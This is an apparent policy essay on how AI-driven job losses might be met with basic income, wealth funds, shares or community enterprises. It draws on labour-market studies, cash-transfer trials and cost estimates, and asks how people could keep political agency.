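The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than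 dismissing those they had.

Brynjolfsson's team does not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller after adjusting for education and in national surveys. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) also found a link only among younger workers, and only a slight effect on overall unemployment. *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) repeated the analysis with records for the whole Finnish population and found no such effect.

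Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that a different comparison suggests the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. High interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom could explain part of the gap.

Layoffs may also follow the slowdown in hiring. *AI could displace one in 11 workers* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's economists think companies tend to save automation layoffs for recessions. They forecast that AI could displace one worker in 11, or about 15 million people at today's level of employment. If all of them were out of work at once, unemployment would reach about 13%, but the peak would probably be lower because some would find new jobs while others were still losing theirs.

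### What AI leaders and their critics propose

In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a plan with three levels of response to unemployment. If unemployment is around 5%, the plan recommends training grants, wage insurance and wider access to investment accounts. At 10%, the priority becomes more generous unemployment insurance. The plan considers lasting income support only at "unprecedented" unemployment, a level it doesn't define. That support might include basic income, a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) or ways of giving people shares in companies. The current unemployment rate is about one percentage point below the mildest scenario.

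Anthropic would benefit from parts of its plan. It wants the investment accounts to be allowed to hold stakes in AI companies, and Fortune (2026) reported that month that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. But it also offers to help pay for its recommendations, and it has committed $200 million to research, including large trials.

*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests paying for a universal basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who raised the money for OpenResearch's cash trial, said in May 2026 that fixed payments alone would not be enough. He now favours giving people an ownership stake, through a public wealth fund or a share of the computing capacity that runs AI. Elon Musk predicts that work will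 be optional within 20 years and that everyone will have a "universal high income", but the remarks Knight quotes don't include an amount or a source of funds.

The economist Anton Korinek, who also works with Anthropic's research institute, argues that if machines can do most tasks, wages fall and the gains go mainly to people who own capital. In his Bank of England lecture *Transformative AI*, Korinek (2026) therefore proposed support that doesn't depend on a job, either as income or as capital that everyone owns. He also worries about how a society without much work would distribute "meaning & agency".

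Some critics would rather protect jobs. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to spend the revenue from AI on jobs in caregiving, education and public services, because workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions. Korinek's work with Joseph Stiglitz partly supports this approach. They find that steering technology towards uses that raise the pay of the lowest earners can be efficient, but becomes less effective as the economy needs less labour.

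The American Enterprise Institute's *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026) argues that a universal basic income makes people dependent and limits their opportunities. The studies partly support this, since OpenResearch's recipients worked less and did not get better jobs. But the objection to dependence assumes that people could otherwise support themselves by working. If AI removes that option, they will depend on a government, a fund or a relative.

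Supporters disagree about timing too. Anthropic reserves basic income for the worst case, while Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen, the nonprofit behind the German pilot, wants it in place before a crisis, according to Mureithi. Her approach would let a government learn how people respond while they still have jobs, but it would also pay many people who don't yet need it.

### Payments that came on top of wages

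About three quarters of the participants in OpenResearch's trial had jobs during it, so most received the $1,000 a month on top of wages. Someone who loses a job to AI and receives the same amount ends up poorer. The average private-sector employee earned $1,307 a week in October, or about $68,000 a year, and the trial's $12,000 a year would replace only 18% of that.

The trials' results on health and happiness overstate how well displaced workers would feel. They may understate how much the payment itself would help, because $1,000 matters more to a household with no other income. Cash improved most outcomes in poor countries, which fits this view. The benefit compared with no payment helps a government decide whether to pay at all, and the loss compared with the old wage shows whether the payment is enough.

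Finland's trial comes closest to studying people who would lose work to AI, since it paid unemployed people. But it left most of them no richer, so it cannot show whether a payment would make up for losing a career.

A much older study suggests that some of the damage from mass unemployment has little to do with money. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. People had far more free time, yet they borrowed fewer library books and took less part in clubs and politics. They were also very poor, because relief payments were a fraction of their old wages, so the study cannot show how they would have fared on a good income.

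### Payments with an end date

Most trials were short, and new ones still are. Recent pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area, funded with money from Google, paid about $1,300 a month for one year, according to Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). A payment meant to replace wages would have to last much longer.

Because their payments are temporary, the trials probably understate how much a permanent income would improve wellbeing, since people can plan around money they expect to keep. They probably also understate how much it would reduce work, since American lottery winners gave up more earnings per dollar received than OpenResearch's households did. The two groups differ, but it would be unwise to assume that a permanent payment would reduce work by only as much as a three-year one.

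### Money from outside

Donors, casino customers and oil companies funded nearly all the payments in these studies. Recipients got the money without anyone nearby paying more tax, so the findings overstate how much a national programme would benefit the population as a whole.

The size of the error depends on the tax. Anthropic's framework would move taxation from labour towards consumption, capital gains and AI use, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. A consumption tax would take back part of the payment. If the government added a 20% tax to everything people buy and shops passed all of it on, $12,000 would buy what $10,000 buys now.

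A tax on AI would fall less directly on recipients. Korinek and his colleague Lee Lockwood suggest that governments study a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models produce, while people are still the economy's main consumers. They think a tax on computing hardware, though it would discourage investment, might work better if AI systems come to use most of the economy's resources. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) discusses both taxes and acknowledges that they would reduce Anthropic's revenue. The income studies don't help in choosing between them. Alaska's oil royalties are similar in that a few companies pay and everyone benefits, but a data centre, unlike an oil field, can often move to a country with lower taxes.

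### Jobs to go back to

After OpenResearch's payments ended, the employment gap between recipients and the control group narrowed, and recipients who had left a job could find another. If AI had taken most of the jobs they were qualified for, some would have stayed out of work, so a break from work may do more lasting harm in that economy than it did in the trial. Young adults reduced their work most, and firms have also become slower to hire them. A 23-year-old who takes two years off might find that the usual entry-level jobs are gone.

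On the other hand, working less would do less harm to everyone else. If ten people apply for every opening and one stops looking, another applicant takes the job and total employment hardly changes. The fall of about 4 percentage points in the trials, which worries critics, would then overstate the lost output, and by more as the economy needed fewer workers.

The option of leaving a job, which German recipients seem to have valued, might also be worth less. A payment makes it easier to leave a bad employer, but it gives workers less bargaining power if software could replace them.

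### Neighbours who received nothing

One mother in the Bay Area pilots was supporting herself and a toddler when her grandfather died. Within three months of her first payment, her mother and sister had moved in, and the money was helping to support four people. If everyone had received payments, her mother and sister would have had their own. Trials may understate what a universal payment would do for families who share money.

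The studies don't show how a large universal payment would affect prices in a rich country. Giving every adult $12,000 would increase demand for flats in cities where nobody can quickly build more. AI might make many goods cheaper, but it would not add land in the middle of Boston. Alaska's dividend is too small to show the effect of a payment that size, and the Kenyan villages where prices barely rose had idle capacity that a rich country may lack.

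Alaska's results probably overstate how well employment would hold up if AI replaced much paid work. Jones and Marinescu think local spending of the dividend created jobs there. If they are right, the same spending would support about half as many jobs once machines did half of the work, so it would offset less of any reduction in work caused by the payments.

Trials could narrow some of these gaps. A study of workers who had just lost their jobs to automation would cost no more than earlier studies, but testing economy-wide effects is much more expensive. Paying 10,000 adults in one town $12,000 a year would cost $120 million a year and use up Anthropic's whole research fund in 20 months.

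### What $1,000 a month would cost

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 275.7 million people aged 16 or over, leaving out members of the armed forces and people in institutions such as prisons. Without the roughly 9 million who are 16 or 17, that is about 267 million adults. The yearly cost is therefore

267 million × $12,000 ≈ $3.2 trillion

In 2025 the US economy produced a little over $30 trillion, and the federal government collected about $5.2 trillion. The table compares the cost of several payments, using amounts that are not adjusted for inflation.

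| Payment | Per person per year | Who would receive it | Yearly cost | Share of GDP | Share of federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month | $12,000 | Every adult | $3.2 trillion | 10% | 62% |
| Cherokee payment, 2018 | $12,559 | Every adult | $3.4 trillion | 11% | 64% |
| Alaska's dividend, 2026 | $1,200 | Every adult | $0.3 trillion | 1% | 6% |
| Alaska's dividend, 2022 | $3,284 | Every adult | $0.9 trillion | 3% | 17% |
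| Baby's First Years | $3,996 | Every child (about 72 million) | $0.3 trillion | 1% | 6% |

Even at $3.2 trillion, the payment would leave a single adult with no other income below the federal poverty line, which is about $16,000.

These are gross costs, and many people would pay back at least as much in tax as they received. If all 163.6 million people in work earned an average of $68,000 and kept working as before, total pay would be about $11 trillion, and an extra flat tax of 29% would cover the payment. Anyone earning less than about $42,000 would receive more than they paid in extra tax. But if AI cut total pay in half, the rate would have to double to about 58%. A tax on wages would raise the least when people needed the payment most, which is the main reason to look for revenue from profits, consumption or AI itself.

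A wealth fund would avoid taxing wages, but it would need to be very large. At the 5% that Alaska may withdraw from its fund each year, paying every adult $12,000 would take $64 trillion, about twice what the United States produces in a year. A fund of $10 trillion would pay each adult about $1,900. The shared ownership that Altman favours would therefore pay amounts closer to Alaska's dividend than to OpenResearch's trial, unless AI made the fund's shares far more valuable.

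Rapid growth would help. If the economy grew by 50%, the same $3.2 trillion would take about 7% of GDP instead of 10%. Whether the government could collect that share would depend on who earned the new income and how easily they could move it abroad.

Paying only people who lose their jobs would cost much less than the universal payment. Replacing half the average wage for the 15 million workers in Goldman's forecast would cost about $0.5 trillion a year, a sixth as much, and would give each of them $34,000 instead of $12,000. This is close to what Anthropic recommends at 10% unemployment. But it is hard to tell who has lost a job to AI, and a benefit that stops when someone finds work discourages them from looking.

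### Which choices the evidence informs

The studies are useful for judging payments of up to about $1,000 a month. A dividend the size of Alaska's has no detectable effect on total employment, while OpenResearch's payment reduced employment moderately. No trial in a rich country has paid everyone close to a normal wage, so any estimate of how Musk's "high income" would affect employment is a guess.

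The Kenyan and Cherokee results favour permanent payments, though not strongly. A government has some reason to choose a smaller permanent payment over a larger temporary one, at least if it wants people to make long-term plans.

The case for giving families cash is stronger for teenagers than for infants, and it rests mainly on one study. In that study, the tribe banked the children's own shares, so the results support paying parents directly more than they support putting money in investment accounts for children.

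Whether to pay everyone is harder to settle. Alaska's results suggest that a small universal payment need not reduce total employment, but Dauphin's suggest that a large one could change what a whole town considers normal. Finland's results are more useful for the next few years, while unemployment is low or moderate. Dropping the requirement to look for work did not make unemployed people work less, and recipients seemed happier. A government could drop this requirement from its unemployment insurance at modest cost, well before it had to decide about a universal income.

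The studies don't show how to tax AI or whether people would do better with shares than with cash. They cover only programmes that countries could fund themselves or that donors funded. Korinek thinks the problem will be most severe between countries, because a country whose workers lose their jobs to foreign AI may have no AI companies to tax. GiveDirectly's Kenyan payments show that money from abroad can work well for villages, but no country has relied on foreign transfers to replace its people's wages.

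## What would protect human agency as well as income?

Work gives people influence as well as a wage. An employer who needs workers has to offer terms that enough of them will accept, and a government that needs their taxes has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, a monthly payment could replace the wage and still leave people with less influence over the companies and governments they depended on. No income study has tested this, so the argument rests on history, political theory and what tribes did after they regained control of their affairs.

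### Paid but no longer needed

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) gives a very gloomy version of the argument, describing an outcome he considers unlikely but catastrophic. Until now, he argues, the owners of capital have depended on everyone else for labour and skills. When industrialisation brought the threat of revolution, rich countries extended the vote and built welfare states. If AI and robots could supply a country's output and military strength, its elite would be best able to fund a universal basic income, but would have no such reason to support one or to pay for public schools.

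Carvalho also worries that governments racing against rivals will exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, which would help those companies take over much of the rest of the economy. They could then threaten to withhold their services from a whole country, much as a union threatens to withhold labour. People might also stop learning to do things that machines do better. He mentions Lee Sedol, a Go champion who lost to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016 and later retired. But other Go players studied the program's moves and improved, and in 2023 one of them beat a top program by exploiting a weakness.

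Carvalho thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. The comparison is loose, since colonists took land by force and brought diseases that killed huge numbers of people, but one part of US history is close to what he fears. By the 1870s the Lakota relied on federal rations, partly because hunters were destroying the bison herds. After an army expedition found gold in the Black Hills, which a treaty had reserved for the Lakota, Congress voted in 1876 to stop the rations until they gave up the land. In 1893 Congress let officials withhold rations from Indian parents who kept their children out of school. The government had little use for the Lakota's labour, so it lost nothing by using the food they depended on to control them.

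In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld compensation of about $105 million for the Black Hills. The Sioux tribes have refused the money because they want the land back, though some members wanted to accept it. With interest, it now exceeds $1 billion. Pine Ridge, a Sioux reservation, is one of the poorest places in the country, so the refusal is good evidence that these tribes' governments don't regard money as a substitute for control.

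Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence without anybody intending it. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because humans do the work in them. A clerk can refuse an illegal order, and a police officer has to live among the people she polices. Each company or ministry may have good reasons to replace its staff with AI, and those that hesitate fall behind. Losses in one area also spread to others, since companies that need fewer workers still have money for lobbying. A basic income would preserve some of people's influence as customers, but even that would shrink if AI companies did most of their business with each other. This is theory, and much depends on whether governments let AI replace judges and police officers or reserve those jobs for people by law.

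### States that live on oil

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already need little from their citizens because they live on oil revenue. In theory, rulers who don't have to tax people don't have to bargain with them either, and can spend some of the oil money to keep them quiet. Early in 2011, as protests spread across the Arab world, the emir of Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and more than a year of free basic food. In 2024 a later emir dissolved the country's elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis were among the better-off people in the world, but their income gave them no way to stop him.

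Researchers disagree about how often oil has this effect. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing oil income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the damage began in the 1970s, when governments took over oil industries that foreign companies had controlled and the profits went to the rulers. Norway was already a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

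If Ross and Andersen are right, a country that has working courts and elections before AI revenue arrives has a better chance of keeping its rulers accountable for that money. But oil states still need soldiers and police, and Carvalho fears that AI could replace them too.

### Why the payments might last anyway

Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, many of whom do no paid work. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) say they think mutual enforcement could keep such transfers going. A rich person who cheats on his taxes faces a legal system funded by other taxpayers, and those taxpayers keep paying because they would face the same punishment if they stopped.

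Trammell and Ho admit that the reply has a weakness. By the same logic, robot owners could support everyone else through gifts, as long as each refused to cooperate with any owner who stopped giving. Nobody proposes relying on such gifts, because a quarrel among the owners could end them.

Pensioners may also be a misleading example, because they vote in large numbers, many of them paid in for decades, and almost every worker expects to become one. Supporters of a basic income have found it harder to organise. *Why Basic Income Support Lacks Political Power in Catalonia* (Social Policy Blog, 2026), by Bru Laín and Aida Martínez Tinaut, uses a 2024 survey of 1,246 residents in which support for a UBI averaged 75%, and was higher among the unemployed and people who struggled to pay their bills. Yet no lasting coalition has formed, and a large pilot that the Catalan government announced in 2021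 never went ahead. Laín and Martínez Tinaut's explanation is that permanent workers have unions and collective bargaining, while the people keenest on a UBI often have unstable jobs or none, and little time or opportunity to organise. The survey can't show whether this is why the idea stalled, and cost may have mattered as much.

About 40% of Americans aged 16 or over already have no job, including students and pensioners. If AI put most adults out of work, the jobless majority could vote to protect its own income for as long as elections decided policy. Carvalho and Kulveit doubt that elections would continue to do so.

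The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs defends UBI on grounds that don't depend on bargaining power. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he distinguishes the legal right to do something from the means to do it, and argues for the highest unconditional income a society can sustain. Someone who can afford to study, look after a parent or leave a bad marriage is freer. In *Beyond Cash*, Nematova and Ryu take a similar view of universal payments in the Marshall Islands, and see the real promise in the choices the money may create. Emigration helped cut the population there by a fifth between 2011 and 2021, from 53,158 to 42,418. Extra income might let one family afford to stay and another afford flights out.

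The German trial supports part of Van Parijs's case, since recipients felt more in control of their lives, although they didn't get better terms at work. Being able to refuse an offer protects a person even when nobody cares whether she refuses, but it gives her power over the other side only if they need her to accept.

### From tribes to whole societies

American Indians made up about 0.4% of the US population in 1970, and neither their labour nor their votes could force Congress to give way. Activists occupied Alcatraz Island in 1969, President Nixon called for an end to federal domination of tribes the next year, and Congress passed the Self-Determination Act in 1975. People with hardly any economic leverage can therefore win back power through protest and law. But this took the tribes about a century, and their success cost other Americans very little. Taxing the main source of a country's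 income would cost its owners far more.

Some of what helped the tribes should also help other communities. Timber output and prices rose when tribes hired their own foresters, and a town that owned part of a local data centre might manage its share better than a distant ministry would. The town would need competent and honest administrators, since tribes with the same legal powers have fared very differently. Reservations where the government merged separate bands are poorer today, so a joint fund may work badly for people who don't think of themselves as one community.

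Cultural fit is harder to transfer. Cornell and Kalt could compare the Apache and Lakota constitutions with how each people governed itself in 1850, but a mixed city of a million people has no single older government to match. Perhaps the lesson is to let residents design their own institution instead of sending every town the same model.

Tribes also differ from whole societies in size and history. The Eastern Band has about 16,000 members, so a voter there may well know someone on the council, while a national fund in the United States would have 267 million adult beneficiaries. Tribes were also recovering powers they had once held, and many still had strong ideas about who belonged and how leaders should behave, whereas most suburbs have no such powers or norms to revive.

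The tribes also developed inside an economy that needed labour. The Choctaw sold their factories' goods to customers outside the reservation, and casinos depend on gamblers' spare income, much of which comes from wages. If AI cut those wages, tribal revenue would fall as well. A casino does well partly because the next town doesn't have one, so casinos could not enrich every community at once.

A national government already has most of the legal powers that tribes lacked in 1970, so the tribal research is a better guide to how much control a country should pass down to smaller communities than to how a nation could keep control of AI. Keeping control would be hardest for countries that import their AI. Carvalho wants advanced countries outside the United States to build their own systems so that they don't depend on a few foreign companies. Within countries, he would use competition law to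 limit how much economic control any company can accumulate, and fill some legislative seats by lottery, which is hard to influence with money in advance.

### Who owns the source of the income

Trammell and Ho rank proposals by how much control they give people over capital, meaning the companies and machines that would produce most income. A UBI gives them little, because citizens can influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund lets the state vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even from companies that move abroad. Under what they call universal basic capital, each person owns shares, votes them and receives the dividends directly. They don't discuss community-run enterprises, the design that tribes know best.

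| Design | Who owns the asset | Who sets the payment | Who can stop it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government stipend | No dedicated asset; usually taxes fund it | The legislature | The legislature, in any budget | Many short trials and Iran's national payments, but no permanent payment that people in a rich country could live on |
| Dividend from a public fund | The state | The legislature, by formula or yearly vote | The legislature, or a governor with a veto | Alaska since 1982 |
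| Individually owned shares | Each person | Company boards, when they declare dividends | The board; the owner, by selling; a government that seizes the shares | Alaska Native corporations since 1971; Russia's vouchers in the 1990s |
| Community-run enterprise | The community | Its council or a separate board | The council or board; the national government, by changing the law | Tribal businesses, with very mixed results |

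A stipend is the quickest option to start and the easiest to cut. A legislature could protect it in the constitution, which Alaska has not done for its dividend, but the payment would then be harder to reduce if revenue collapsed.

Trammell and Ho say that a public fund clearly gives citizens more control than a UBI. In Alaska, though, the state government holds most of that control. Residents don't vote the fund's shares and can't withdraw their part of it. A state that lived entirely on such a fund and didn't need to tax anyone would look rather like an oil state. Its citizens would depend heavily on the rules about who appoints the managers and what the government may spend.

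Shares put the asset in people's own hands, but each person's vote would be tiny. Suppose the US government gave all 267 million adults equal parts of a 20% stake in the largest AI companies. Each would have

0.2 ÷ 267 million ≈ 1 vote in 1.3 billion

which is less influence than a single vote in a national election. If they voted together, the boards would have to take them seriously, but someone would have to organise them, and that is one reason to hold the shares in a common fund.

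Owners can also sell their stakes. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled many of the most valuable firms, partly through later auctions that favoured them.

Alaska has a more encouraging example, separate from its dividend. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Native land claims by transferring 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to regional and village corporations, and about 80,000 Alaska Natives became their shareholders. Shareholders generally cannot sell these shares unless they vote as a group to allow it, which has kept the companies in Native hands for more than 50 years. The regional corporations must also share 70% of their income from timber and minerals with one another. Their results have been uneven, and several came close to collapse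 in the 1980s. Children born after 1971 received shares only if existing shareholders voted to issue them or someone passed shares on, so the question of who counts as a member arose here too.

Trammell and Ho give several reasons for a government to hand out shares rather than leave people to buy them with a basic income. Many people would save too little, and a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. Widespread ownership might also protect people who own nothing, because it would leave the richest owners with less power over politics.

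Trammell and Ho's most extreme design would give every citizen a piece of valuable equipment with a switch that could shut it down or destroy it. People could then stop production as strikers do. They offer this mainly to illustrate the principle and acknowledge immense risks. Like a strike, it would work only if many owners acted together and nobody could quickly replace the machines.

A community-run enterprise gives its members the most direct say but also exposes them most to its failures. When the Ho-Chunk Nation closed its casinos in 2020, members' payments and the government's budget both suffered. A diversified fund would have been safer. Communities can also combine designs, as the Eastern Band does by running a casino and paying its members a dividend.

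Any of these would be easier to set up while employers still need workers. Anthropic suggests that if AI becomes a general substitute for labour, governments could give companies incentives to manage displacement gradually, which would allow more time to prepare. Public demand may come late, though. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected one on themselves.

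### How DeepMind researchers compare policies

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) treats agency as a goal alongside income. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Jacobs and Imas are economists at Google DeepMind, and the DeepMind Institute published their essay as their own view, not Google's official position. They evaluate eleven policies on agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across different scenarios, and feasibility.

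It makes sense to judge agency and welfare separately, because a combined score can hide a loss of power. Suppose, for illustration, that a stipend scored 9 out of 10 for welfare and 2 for agency, while a community enterprise scored 4 for welfare and 7 for agency. Both average 5.5, yet people would live very differently under them. Feasibility can favour the stipend, since a government can start mailing cheques long before it can build hundreds of competent local institutions.

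Another Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated evaluation with multiple agents to compare 24 labour, welfare and tax policies in conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human work. The paper recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and targeted industrial policy. Such a strategy should do tolerably well whichever future arrives.

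A negative income tax might suit an uncertain future because it costs relatively little while most people earn and turns into something close to a UBI if earnings disappear. But it gives people no more power over the state than a UBI would, because the legislature sets both the guarantee and the rate. Officials would also need to track everyone's income. Automated scoring depends on its designers' assumptions and those built into its models, so it is more useful for comparing trade-offs than as evidence of what a policy would do.

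### Would basic income be a distraction?

The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks basic income diverts attention from jobs and political power. In *Why Universal Basic Income Is a Bad Idea* (2019), he compared it to the bread and circuses with which Roman rulers pacified the masses. He wanted citizens to use democratic politics to get governments to strengthen existing benefits and create well-paid jobs. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue for steering AI towards tools that make workers more useful, so that employers keep needing them.

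Acemoglu and Johnson expected AI to push down many people's wages without causing mass joblessness. If they are right, the objection is strong, because workers would still have bargaining power worth defending, and a payment that persuaded politicians to neglect it could leave them worse off. If AI does cause mass joblessness, a job that exists only because the government funds it would give a worker little more leverage than a stipend, since the legislature could end either. The job would still bring people together every day, which would give them a chance to organise. Laín and Martínez Tinaut's account suggests that many UBI supporters lack that chance.

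OpenResearch's recipients were as active in politics as the control group, so there is little sign that cash itself pacifies people. Acemoglu's complaint that it does applies better to leaders who offer money instead of a share in decisions, as Kuwait's emir arguably did in 2011. A government can offer both money and a share in decisions. For example, members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians receive casino payments from a tribe whose council they can vote out.
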